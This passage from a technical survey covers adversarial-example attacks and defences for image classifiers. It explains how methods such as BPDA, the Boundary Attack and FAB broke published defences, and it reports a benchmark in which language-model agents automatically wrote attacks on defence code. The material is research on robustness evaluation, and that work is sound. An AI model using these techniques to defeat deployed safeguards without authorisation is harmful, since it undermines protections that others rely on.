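Two other defences covered in the same paper failed against existing attacks. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* proposed one of them, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and uses a bounded ReLU, whose output cannot exceed 1. The proposal claimed that attacks would need visible changes. With both measures, the mean distance on MNIST rose from 2.04 to 2.58. The noise accounted for all of the gain, since it gave 2.66 alone, while the bounded ReLU alone gave 2.14.

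The training noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, so a typical noisy image lay about 8.4 from the original in l2 distance, much farther than the 2.58 that fooled the network. A smaller perturbation can succeed because an attacker chooses a direction that changes the classification, whereas random noise spreads over all directions. Randomized smoothing also uses Gaussian noise, but it adds noise during classification too and takes a vote over the resulting predictions, which makes a certificate possible.

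APE-GAN is a filter trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network produces images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the generator to make them realistic. APE-GAN's generator learns to turn an adversarial example into a clean version. It was trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, but its inventors claimed that it also worked against much stronger attacks.

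Carlini and Wagner attacked the filter and the classifier together as a single network. Every attack succeeded, and the mean distance rose by only about 6%, from 2.04 to 2.17. They also found that the filter strengthened the attacker's faint lines, leaving the "cleaned" images on average about 35% further from the originals than the adversarial images had been.

### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN also relies on a generator, G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into an image of a digit. To classify an image x, Defense-GAN searches for the z whose output is closest to x and gives G(z) to the classifier. This projects x onto the set of images that the generator can produce. If this set contains only plausible digits, the projection should discard adversarial changes. The defence works with any existing classifier and does not require knowledge of the attack.

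The search for z uses many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points. The white-box test in the Defense-GAN paper treated every step as another layer of the network and computed gradients through all of them. With no limit on the distance, the Carlini and Wagner attack fooled the weakest version of the defence on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) took these low figures as a sign that the attack was not working properly, because a working attack with no distance limit should always succeed.

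Their first attack looked for adversarial examples within the generator's own set of images. They minimised

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

over z, where ℓ is a penalty that falls as the classifier is fooled. The gradient only has to pass through the generator once, so the long chain of search steps is no longer a problem. The attack ran for 50,000 steps per image, took less than a minute each time and always succeeded. The mean distance was 1.46 times that of an attack on the undefended classifier.

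A perfect projection would leave such an image unchanged, because it already belongs to the set, and the classifier would then get it wrong. The attack fails in practice because Defense-GAN's search is imperfect. Even when the generator can produce an image exactly, the search often settles on a slightly different one, which the classifier labels correctly.

### An approximate gradient on the backward pass

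Athalye and colleagues attacked the real version with a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Calculating a neural network's gradient takes a forward pass, which computes the output from the image, and a backward pass, which works back from the output to find how each pixel affects it. BPDA runs the true defence on the forward pass but replaces the troublesome component with a simpler function on the backward pass.

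Consider a filter that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and a standard attack has no direction to follow. Over a larger range, though, the output rises about as fast as the input. For a filter p with p(x) ≈ x, BPDA treats the derivative of p as 1, which gives

∇ₓ f(p(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at p(x)

The attacker filters the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image and uses it to take a step from the unfiltered one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. Keeping the real filter on the forward pass is important, because Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

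BPDA cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%, with successful attacks having a "normalised" l2 distortion of at most 0.0051. This is almost certainly an l2 distance of 4.0, which assumes that Athalye and colleagues divided the distance by the 784 pixels. If they divided the squared distance, the radius would be 2.0. Their appendix supports the first reading because it gives the mean distance for the undefended classifier as 0.0019 normalised and 1.45 without normalising, and 1.45 divided by 784 is 0.00185. The 1.45 could conceivably be a squared distance itself, but it is close to the distances that untargeted attacks need on other undefended MNIST networks (about 1.36 to 1.40).

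An l2 distance of 4.0 is enough to flip 16 pixels from black to white, or to change every pixel by 0.14. It is slightly more than the 3.81 at which people began to notice the attack on kernel density estimation. Carlini (2018) told a conference audience that the team had broken Defense-GAN "only partially" and suggested it as a challenge for others. The classifier still got 55% of the images right, and the result is very weak evidence about a radius of 1.5, where the same attack would leave at least that much accuracy and perhaps much more. But 55% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the attack's success on the ideal version gives some reason to think a better attack exists.

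### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the design of a defence, as opposed to masking that a network happens to learn in training. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, all of which came with claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely, and Defense-GAN, the only one they tested on MNIST, was the exception. They describe three types:

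| Type | Cause | Example | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step has no derivative, or numerical errors make it wrong | Coding each pixel as a string of 0s and 1s | BPDA |
| Stochastic | Random choices at test time change the gradient on every run | Randomly switching off units | Averaging the gradient over many random draws |
| Exploding or vanishing | A long chain of computations makes the gradient huge or tiny | Defense-GAN's search for z | Searching over z directly, or BPDA |

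Some results can reveal the problem before anyone has built a better attack:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on distance succeeds on fewer than 100% of images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none.
- A larger distance limit does not raise the success rate.

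None of these could happen if the gradient-based attack were working properly. The pixel-coding defence in the table showed one of these signs in its own paper, which used CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity limit. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against a white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another model. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. Passing all five checks does not prove robustness, and Athalye and colleagues note that the list may not cover every case of masking.

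### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 researchers had largely accepted that they should attack their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the reported figure. They used only existing techniques, which they believed the original evaluations had applied badly.

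One of the thirteen is an MNIST classifier built from generative models that scores each digit by how well it would explain the image. For each digit, it draws ten random codes and adds up four terms to get the score. A detector then rejects images with unusual probabilities. In the original tests, attacks that could shift every pixel by 0.5 failed to bring accuracy to zero. That should have been a warning, because shifts of that size can turn any image into the same uniform grey, on which every classifier can only guess.

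Tramèr and colleagues found that the random draws made the classifier mislabel an unaltered image 5 to 10% of the time when they submitted it repeatedly. Only one of the four terms differed much between digits. They attacked that term alone, using 100 draws per digit to steady the gradient, and cut accuracy to below 5% at an l-infinity limit of 0.3. The detector flagged about 20% of these adversarial examples. A more careful attack got past both the classifier and the detector about 90% of the time on each image, and always succeeded once they fixed the random draws.

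Another MNIST defence is meant for attacks that change a limited number of pixels. It breaks an image down into frequencies, keeps the strongest ones and rebuilds the image from them before classifying it. Its reported accuracy was over 75% when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although 25 are enough to change how a person classifies the image. The adversarial examples in that test were built against the classifier without the filter. Tramèr and colleagues included the filter in an existing attack, which was easy because every step was already differentiable. The median attack then changed 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 on an undefended network. Neither of these attacks was evaluated in l2 distance, so they do not add to the l2 figures above, but the mistakes they exposed do not depend on the distance used.

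### Language-model agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own analysis. Language-model agents have since automated some of them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which an agent gets the code of a published defence and 1,000 images and has to produce adversarial examples. It contains 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, filtered from more than 600,000, and 24 simplified implementations from a self-study course. An agent breaks a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half its original value. For MNIST, the benchmark uses an l-infinity limit of 0.3.

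In the March 2025 version, an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real implementations and 13 of the 24 simplified ones. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified ones but only 13% of the real ones. In the July version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations and 79% of the simplified ones, while a pool of several agents broke 37% and 87%. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so current agents would probably score higher.

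The March version also records where the best agent got stuck. It ran 31 of the 51 real defences in the required form and computed gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a multi-step attack on 11. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could follow the gradient but never found a correct way around the obfuscation. Much of the difficulty was unrelated to robustness. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that version did not contain.

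The cost was low, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence depending on the model. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating a success as a definitive break of the published method, because their implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned. An agent's failure is even weaker evidence, because it may come from a software problem.

### Why the original tests missed so much

The most common mistake was to attack the classifier without its defence. Blurring an image removes about 80% of the adversarial examples that the l2 attack builds for the bare classifier. But a blur is another layer of the network, and once the attack includes it, the l2 distance needed to fool the classifier does not increase. The frequency filter failed for the same reason, as did the detectors that had been tested only against attacks that ignored them.

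In other cases the attack covered the whole defence but optimised a poor objective. One of the thirteen defences, tested on CIFAR-10, adds noise to an image and rejects it if the scores shift in an unusual way. It detects attacks that maximise the classifier's confidence, because the confidence is too high, and attacks that minimise distance, because the images are too close to the decision boundary. More computing time would not help either attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the scores of a natural image from another class. With an allowance for the noise, this attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector every time.

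Some evaluations stopped their attacks too early. Another of the thirteen defences trains several networks to disagree, and its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48% after ten-step attacks. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and running for 250 steps reduced it to 10%. With repeated attempts and a second kind of attack, accuracy fell to zero.

### From one broken defence to a whole class

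A successful attack gives an upper bound on the robust accuracy of one trained model. If it brings accuracy close to zero within the claimed distance, it refutes the claim for that model. It doesn't show that detectors, autoencoders or generative filters can never work, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated might still improve robustness. But repeated failures make success less likely. Three of the thirteen defences combined several networks, each in a different way, and all three failed.

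The MNIST distances are mostly averages for attacks on chosen target digits. The undefended networks also differed between papers, with average distances from 1.64 to 2.05. MagNet's average of 2.25 is therefore not directly comparable with the second-network detector's 2.31, and neither average shows how many images an attacker could break within a distance of 1.5.

Although the attack failed against the real Defense-GAN, its result applies more widely beyond a single defence than any other here. It found images at an l2 distance of about 2.1 from the originals that the generator can produce and the classifier gets wrong. Any exact projection onto the generator's set of outputs leaves these images unchanged, so improving the search for the nearest output cannot help. A defender would have to change the generator or the classifier, or rely on the search remaining inexact.

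## Re-measurements of adversarially trained and generative classifiers

Adversarial training teaches an ordinary network using adversarial examples, either alongside clean images or in place of them, and adds no detector or filter for an attacker to get around. In 2018 Schott and colleagues described one version of it as the only defence then considered effective. Yet different attacks on the same network, the best-known adversarially trained one for MNIST, have put its empirical robust accuracy at l2 radius 1.5 at 96%, 88%, 37%, 26% and 12%.

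Researchers obtained the lower figures by running new kinds of attack on trained models that others had already tested. Retesting other networks in this way showed that earlier tests had overestimated their robustness by a smaller amount, and for some networks the measured robustness barely changed.

### A network trained against l-infinity changes

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another. They look for network weights θ that minimise the average over the training images of

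max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : no pixel of δ exceeds 0.3 }

where y is the correct digit and the loss L is large when the network gives that digit a low probability. The inner problem is an attack on the current network, and the outer problem is training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point near the image, PGD repeats the step

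x′ ← Π( x′ + 0.01 · sign(∇L) )

in which Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than 0.3 from its original value. The MNIST network trained on the results of 40 such steps per image. Weaker attacks were not enough: networks that trained on the one-step fast gradient sign method had no robustness against PGD at this limit.

At l-infinity 0.3, the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy against PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. A normally trained network of the same design fell to 6.4% under a single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images, and it always reached a similar loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

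All of this concerned l-infinity, the only distance used in training. Mądry and colleagues also tested the network against an l2 version of PGD and reported "significant resistance", with quite good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5. Schott and colleagues read a median distance of more than 5 off the accompanying graph. That should have raised doubts, because Mądry and colleagues had said that changes of 4.5 could confuse a person.

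### Following the boundary without gradients

The first attack to contradict the l2 result, the Boundary Attack, does not use gradients. Brendel and colleagues designed it for models whose only visible output is a label. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and proposes small random moves that also bring the image slightly closer to the original. It keeps a move if the model still gets the image wrong, and otherwise draws another. The attack therefore travels along the boundary between right and wrong answers, adjusting its step size according to how often its moves succeed.

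Schott and colleagues ran this attack and many others on several MNIST models, including the network released by Mądry and colleagues, and kept the closest adversarial example for each image. Where a model had no usable gradients, they estimated gradients by changing the pixels and measuring how the scores changed. The table gives the percentage of test images still classified correctly at radius 1.5. ABS is Schott and colleagues' own model, explained later in this section.

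| Attack | Undefended network | l-infinity-trained network | Nearest neighbour | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from another network | 14 | 94 | 90 | 94 |
| Iterative gradient attack | 13 | 88 | – | – |
| Same, with estimated gradients | 37 | 88 | 62 | 87 |
| DeepFool | 18 | 91 | – | – |
| Same, with estimated gradients | 30 | 90 | 55 | 83 |
| Pointwise Attack (label only) | 91 | 71 | 89 | 94 |
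| Boundary Attack (label only) | 21 | 37 | 73 | 83 |
| Closest result from all attacks | 8 | 35 | 53 | 80 |

On the l-infinity-trained network, every attack that used gradients left between 88% and 96% accuracy. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 37% and found a median distance of 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the undefended network under all attacks. A one-step gradient attack failed on more than half of the images at any distance. The Boundary Attack's greater success and the one-step attack's failure are both warning signs of obfuscated gradients. The network also did worse than nearest neighbour, which is not designed to be robust.

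The Boundary Attack is not always the strongest. Schott and colleagues also tested a version of ABS that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The Boundary Attack left this model with 91% accuracy and a median distance of 6.0, whereas DeepFool with estimated gradients left it with 41% accuracy. Using the Boundary Attack alone would have overestimated this model's robustness, as the gradient attacks did for the l-infinity-trained network.

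### Why nearly binary pixels hide the gradient

The l-infinity attacks on the trained network seemed to work properly, so its gradients cannot be useless in general. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found an explanation in its first layer. Most of the filters there have very small weights. Three have a single large weight each and act on one pixel at a time, approximately as

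ReLU( w · (x − t) )

where x is the brightness of the pixel, w is the weight and t is a threshold. Two of these filters have a threshold of 0.3, with weights of 0.6 and 1.34. The third has a threshold of 0.7 and a weight of 0.86. The filter with the largest weight outputs 0 for a black pixel and still outputs 0 if the pixel brightens to 0.3. At full white it outputs 0.94. Its slope is zero all the way up to the threshold.

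This works well against l-infinity changes because nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white. An attacker limited to changing each pixel by 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white one from 1 to 0.7, and neither change crosses a threshold. The large-weight filters therefore never switch on or off, so the loss is smooth, though rather flat, and PGD can follow it.

An l2 attacker can make larger changes to fewer pixels. For example, within a distance of 1.5, it can brighten nine black pixels to 0.5 and switch on filters at all of them. But the gradient at the original image gives almost no information about which pixels to choose, because the relevant filters are off and have zero slope. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss along the directions chosen by PGD and by a gradient-free attack, and found that it was step-shaped. PGD had searched at right angles to the direction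 that worked.

Schott and colleagues found further evidence for the role of thresholds by training a network on clean images alone, with every pixel rounded to black or white. The network kept 64% accuracy against l-infinity changes of 0.3, while an undefended network without the rounding kept none. Against l2 changes of 1.5, the network with rounding kept only 3%, because rounding can turn a change of just 0.5 in a pixel into a full change from black to white.

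An alternative explanation was that adversarial training makes gradients small. Tramèr and Boneh object that this would not explain why gradient attacks do so well on the same network in l-infinity. They also found the same effect in a new network trained by the same method, so it is not specific to the released one. At an l2 radius of 2, the new network kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. PGD was the stronger attack on an undefended network, leaving 11.0% accuracy compared with 31.0% for the Boundary Attack.

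Schott and colleagues describe the original network as overfitted to l-infinity. Tramèr and Boneh consider this somewhat unfair, because the network does what it was trained to do. The mistake was in the measurement of its l2 robustness.

### Searching one linear region at a time

Each on-off pattern of a ReLU network's units corresponds to a flat-sided region of the space of images in which the network is linear. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, use this for an l2 attack. Within one region, finding the closest misclassified image z to an original x means minimising

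‖z − x‖₂² subject to Az ≤ b and 0 ≤ zₖ ≤ 1

One row of A requires a wrong digit to score at least as high as the correct one, and the other rows keep z inside the region. This is a quadratic program with a single minimum, which standard methods can find. Solving it in every region would give the exact minimal adversarial distance, but there are far too many regions, so the attack searches a few hundred of them:

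1. Take the closest training image of some other digit and move it in a straight line towards x until the label is about to change. This gives a first point on the boundary.
2. Choose a random point near the best one so far, with a preference for points on the side facing x.
3. If the point lies in a region the search has not visited, solve the quadratic program there and keep the answer if it is closer to x.
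4. Repeat for 500 regions, then start again from a different digit.

The solver works on a dual problem, whose value never exceeds the true minimum in the region. Once that value passes the best distance found so far, the region cannot contain an improvement, and the solver moves to the next one. The attack does not follow the gradient of the loss, so a flat loss does not hinder it, and it has no step size to tune. But it is slow. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it took 150 hours on one GPU, compared with 55 hours for a long version of the Carlini and Wagner attack and under a minute for DeepFool.

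On the first 500 MNIST test images, the attack reduced the l-infinity-trained network's accuracy at radius 1.5 to 25.8%, compared with 35% under all of Schott and colleagues' attacks together. At radius 2, it reduced accuracy to 3.2%, while the best of the other attacks in the comparison reduced it to 53.6%.

The comparison included PGD with 10,000 random restarts per image, which lowered accuracy at radius 1.5 only from 88.6% to 74.8%. The restarts had little effect because a random change with an l2 length of 1.5 moves a typical pixel by about 0.05, far less than the threshold of 0.3, so nearly every restart began with the same filters switched off. Consistent results from many restarts are therefore weak evidence that an attack has found the closest adversarial examples.

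### The FAB attack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, went back to gradients but used them differently. Their attack, known as FAB, resembles DeepFool in treating the network as linear around the current image. If f_c is the score of the correct digit c and f_l that of another digit l, the estimated l2 distance to the boundary between them is

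| f_l − f_c | / ‖ ∇f_l − ∇f_c ‖₂

FAB picks the digit whose estimated boundary is nearest. It finds the points on that boundary closest to the current image and to the original image, both within the valid pixel range. It then moves slightly past a weighted average of the two, in which the original's point has a weight of up to a tenth. DeepFool instead steps straight to the boundary and stops as soon as the label changes, regardless of how far the image has drifted from the original. After each success, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues, so it keeps finding closer adversarial examples. Random restarts begin at half the smallest distance found so far.

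Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect FAB. If two scores differ by 2.7 and the gradient difference has length 3, the estimated distance is 0.9. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives 270/300, which is still 0.9. The inflated scores of defensive distillation would therefore not affect the attack. Croce and Hein give an example from CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity limit, in which ordinary PGD left a defended network with 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the scores by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any adjustment.

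The next table compares attacks on the l-infinity-trained MNIST network. It again shows the percentage of the first 500 test images still classified correctly. The last column shows results for FAB on an undefended network. PGD and FAB each used 100 restarts.

| l2 radius | Carlini and Wagner | PGD | Linear regions | FAB | FAB, undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 73.6 | 65.4 | 46.2 |
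| 1.5 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 25.8 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| 2.0 | 64.4 | 57.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Croce and Hein think FAB succeeds on this network because it uses the gradient's direction but not its size. The formula above suggests a more specific reason. When the gradient is small, the estimated distance to the boundary is large, so FAB takes long steps, which can carry pixels past the threshold when shorter steps would not.

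It is also much faster than the linear-region attack, taking under three minutes for 1,000 MNIST images with ten restarts. At radius 1.5, accuracy was 47.0% after a single run, 20.6% with ten restarts and 12.2% with 100. Because accuracy was still falling between ten and 100 restarts, the true figure may be lower still.

At radius 1.5, l-infinity training therefore gains about five percentage points over no defence, and at radius 2 it gains nothing. There may be a real benefit at radius 1, where the difference is 19 points. The average distances of the adversarial examples show how much a weak attack can distort such comparisons:

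| Attack | Undefended | Trained against l-infinity | Trained against l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.13 | 4.95 | 3.10 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.01 | 1.76 | 2.35 |
| FAB | 1.00 | 1.12 | 2.24 |

The network trained against l-infinity perturbations is the most robust of the three in l2 when measured with DeepFool, but barely more robust than the undefended one when measured with FAB. The three attacks give much closer results on the undefended network, so a researcher who tested an attack only there would have little reason to distrust it.

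### Networks trained for certification

The robustness of other networks was overestimated by less, and they still appear much more robust than an undefended network. Croce and colleagues attacked MNIST networks trained with two methods that make robustness easier to prove. One enlarges the linear regions around the training images, and the other, by Wong and Kolter, minimises a provable upper bound on the loss. The figures are accuracies on 500 images at an l2 radius of 1.5. The undefended network kept 7.8% accuracy at this radius under the linear-region attack.

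| Training method and limit | Carlini and Wagner | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger regions, l-infinity 0.1 | 64.2 | 42.8 | 25.0 |
| Wong and Kolter, l-infinity 0.1 | 83.4 | 60.0 | 47.8 |
| Larger regions, l2 0.3 | 62.2 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| Wong and Kolter, l2 0.3 | 74.0 | 71.6 | 69.2 |

These results do not cast doubt on the proofs. The networks trained for l2 were meant to have certificates at a radius of 0.3, and the attacks went out to more than five times that distance. Beyond the certified radius, the only evidence of robustness was that earlier attacks had failed, as with an empirical defence, so a network's robustness there could be badly overestimated even if its certificates were sound.

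The overestimates are greatest for the two networks trained against l-infinity perturbations. On the Wong and Kolter version, the Carlini and Wagner attack missed adversarial examples for more than a third of the images. Results for the l2-trained networks were more consistent, although the attacks differed more at larger distances. At radius 2.5, the l2-trained Wong and Kolter network kept 20.2% accuracy under PGD, 16.6% under the Carlini and Wagner attack and 7.8% under the linear-region attack.

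### Training against l2 attacks

Adversarial training can target l2 by using an attack that limits the total length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, and steps along the gradient instead of its sign. Croce and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way with a radius of 2. It classifies 98.6% of clean test images correctly, almost as many as an undefended network. Croce and Hein later ran FAB on what seems to be the same network, since the two papers report identical linear-region results at every radius.

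| l2 radius | Carlini and Wagner | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Linear regions | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| 1.5 | 84.8 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| 2.0 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| 2.5 | 46.4 | 36.6 | 41.6 | 39.2 |
| 3.0 | 17.2 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 11.0 |

The attacks that reduced the l-infinity-trained network's measured accuracy from 77% to 12% at radius 1.5 made almost no difference here. Three different search methods give accuracies within 0.2 points of each other at that radius, where an undefended network's accuracy is about 7%. PGD, which did badly against the l-infinity-trained network, is slightly stronger than the other attacks from radius 2 onwards. This agreement is much better evidence of robustness than a high score under one attack, but it still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because all of the attacks could be missing the same adversarial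 examples.

Tramèr and Boneh trained their own l2 network, also with a radius of 2. On 1,000 images, its accuracy at that radius was 71.8% against a combination of PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack and the Boundary Attack. Gradients were useful for attacking this network, as accuracy was 74.7% under PGD alone and 81.7% under the gradient-free Boundary Attack alone.

They were surprised that the l2-trained network did not also learn thresholds that hide its gradients, because doing so would have lowered its training loss. The training attack is PGD, and the l-infinity-trained network, which has such thresholds, kept 78.1% accuracy against l2 PGD at radius 2. The l2-trained network kept 74.7%, even though it was trained against that attack. The thresholds would also have made the l2-trained network much less robust to stronger attacks.

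Tramèr and Boneh also trained a network on l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks together, using whichever attack worked best on each image. The network learned thresholds that defend against l-infinity changes, but these also hid the gradients from the l2 attacks. At an l2 radius of 2, accuracy was 75.7% under PGD, 59.7% under the Boundary Attack and 56.0% under all the l2 attacks combined. Adversarial training with a strong gradient attack can therefore produce gradient masking, and a good result for one l2-trained network does not show that another is robust.

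### Analysis by Synthesis

Schott and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with a different kind of classifier, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). It contains ten generative models, one for each digit. Each is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and can also produce plausible images from random codes. The codes here are lists of just eight numbers. Write G_y(z) for the image that the model of digit y builds from code z. The score of digit y for an image x is then, apart from a constant,

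max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − P(z) ]

where σ is a fixed scale and P(z) is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less typical. ABS chooses the digit with the highest score. In effect, it asks each model for its best copy of the image and picks the digit whose copy is closest, with an allowance for how unusual a code the copy needs.

Defense-GAN also rebuilds the image, but then passes the result to an ordinary classifier, which Schott and colleagues consider as easy to fool as before. ABS has no such classifier, and it discards each autoencoder's encoder after training because an attacker could exploit that neural network. To find the best code for each digit, ABS tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best of them with 50 steps of gradient descent.

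The search in ABS makes it hard to compute gradients for the whole classifier, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. They used estimated gradients and label-only attacks, and designed a new attack for ABS, Latent Descent. This attack finds the wrong digit with the highest score, moves the image 1% of the way towards that digit's copy, and repeats until the label changes. A final search moves the image as close to the original as possible while keeping the changed label.

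At an l2 radius of 1.5, ABS kept 85% accuracy against Latent Descent, 83% against the Boundary Attack and 80% against all the attacks combined. The median distance to an adversarial example was 2.3. The closest adversarial examples mostly looked like something between two digits, whereas those for the l-infinity-trained network made little sense to people. Under l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, ABS had only 8% accuracy. The version that rounds pixels to black or white kept 77% under the same limit, but only 39% at an l2 radius of 1.5.

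The 80% is harder to interpret than the figures for l2-trained networks, because it comes from the inventors' own evaluation and neither the linear-region study nor the FAB study included ABS. The linear-region attack cannot be used on ABS, which is not piecewise linear. Latent Descent might also miss closer adversarial examples. With the codes held fixed, it raises the wrong digit's score as fast as possible, because the gradient of that score points straight at that digit's copy. But it is not designed to lower the correct digit's score, and an attack that did both might work better.

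ABS is also not clearly better than adversarial training for l2, which Schott and colleagues did not include in their comparison. The l2-trained network in the table above kept 83.4% accuracy at radius 1.5, and its accuracy falls below 50% at a distance of about 2.3, the same as the median adversarial distance for ABS. The test images and attacks differed, so small differences between the two mean little.

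### A lower bound that is not quite a proof

Unlike the other empirical defences in this section, ABS came with an estimate from below. Its scores depend on l2 distances between images, and changing an image by a distance ε can change its distance to any other image by at most ε. Suppose the correct digit's copy lies at distance a from the original image, and the closest image that a wrong digit's model can produce lies at distance d. After the change, the correct copy is at most a + ε away, and the wrong model can get no closer than d − ε. Leaving aside the penalty for unusual codes, the wrong digit cannot win as long as a + ε is less than d − ε, or

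ε < (d − a) / 2

If a is 3 and d is 5, the label is safe up to a distance of 1. The full formula reduces this distance somewhat, to allow for the possibility that the wrong digit's copy has a more typical code, and takes the smallest result over the nine wrong digits. The mean radius over the MNIST test set was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for the version with rounded pixels. Schott and colleagues compare this with a guaranteed mean of 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko reached in 2017 for a network with 99% accuracy.

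The results are not fully comparable, because the ABS figure assumes that d is the true minimum. The search for the closest image a model can produce may stop at one that is close but not the closest. If it returns a distance of 5 when the true minimum is 4.6, the computed radius is 1 instead of 0.8. Such errors always make the radius too large. Schott and colleagues state this assumption and give reasons to think the error is small: the code has only eight dimensions, the model varies smoothly with it, and repeating the search with different random seeds changed the mean by only about 0.005. The repeated searches are good evidence of consistency, but a certificate would need a proof that no closer image exists.

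A second problem is that the argument assumes ABS also finds the best code for the altered image, but in practice it uses the same limited search. ABS could therefore miss a good copy of the correct digit and misclassify the image, even within a correctly calculated radius.

A mean radius also gives little information about accuracy at a given distance. Radii are never negative, so even if every individual radius were right, a mean of 0.690 would allow at most 46% of the images to have a radius of 1.5 or more. The actual share is probably far smaller, which would leave most of the 80% of images that survived the attacks at radius 1.5 without even a conditional guarantee at that radius.

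## Deterministic proofs of l2 robustness on MNIST

A deterministic proof uses an inequality that covers every input within the radius. The radii calculated for ABS are not certificates, because they rely on a search that might miss a closer image. A deterministic proof has no stated chance of error, and repeating the calculation gives the same answer, apart from rounding. Most results on MNIST use a radius of 1.58, which Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) chose in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* to match an earlier l-infinity limit. Among the main methods, the highest certified robust accuracy at that radius is 73.0%, achieved by a classifier that compares images with stored examples rather than a neural network.

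### From a margin to a certified radius

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. For a classifier that turns an image x into a list of scores F(x), this means

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

Suppose the classifier labels x as digit y, and let j be any other digit. An attacker who moves the image by a distance ε wants to lower the score of y by some amount a and raise the score of j by some amount b. Both changes belong to the same list of scores, so a² + b² can be at most L²ε². The sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, at Lε/√2 each, so the lead of y over j shrinks by at most √2·Lε. The label therefore cannot change as long as this is less than the margin M(x), which gives

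certified radius = M(x) / (L√2)

If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 4.1 and 1.6, the margin is 2.5 and the certified radius is 2.5/1.414, or 1.77. If the predicted label is correct, the image counts towards certified robust accuracy at radius 1.58 but not at radius 2.

The factor √2 applies when L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores. Some networks only guarantee that each score separately has Lipschitz constant L. Then a and b can both reach Lε, so the certified radius is M/(2L), or 1.25 in the example.

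Once L is known, certifying an image takes almost no extra computation, because classifying it already produces the margin. The difficulty is finding an L that is both valid and small.

### Why an ordinary network gets almost no guarantee

A network is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore a valid L for the whole network.

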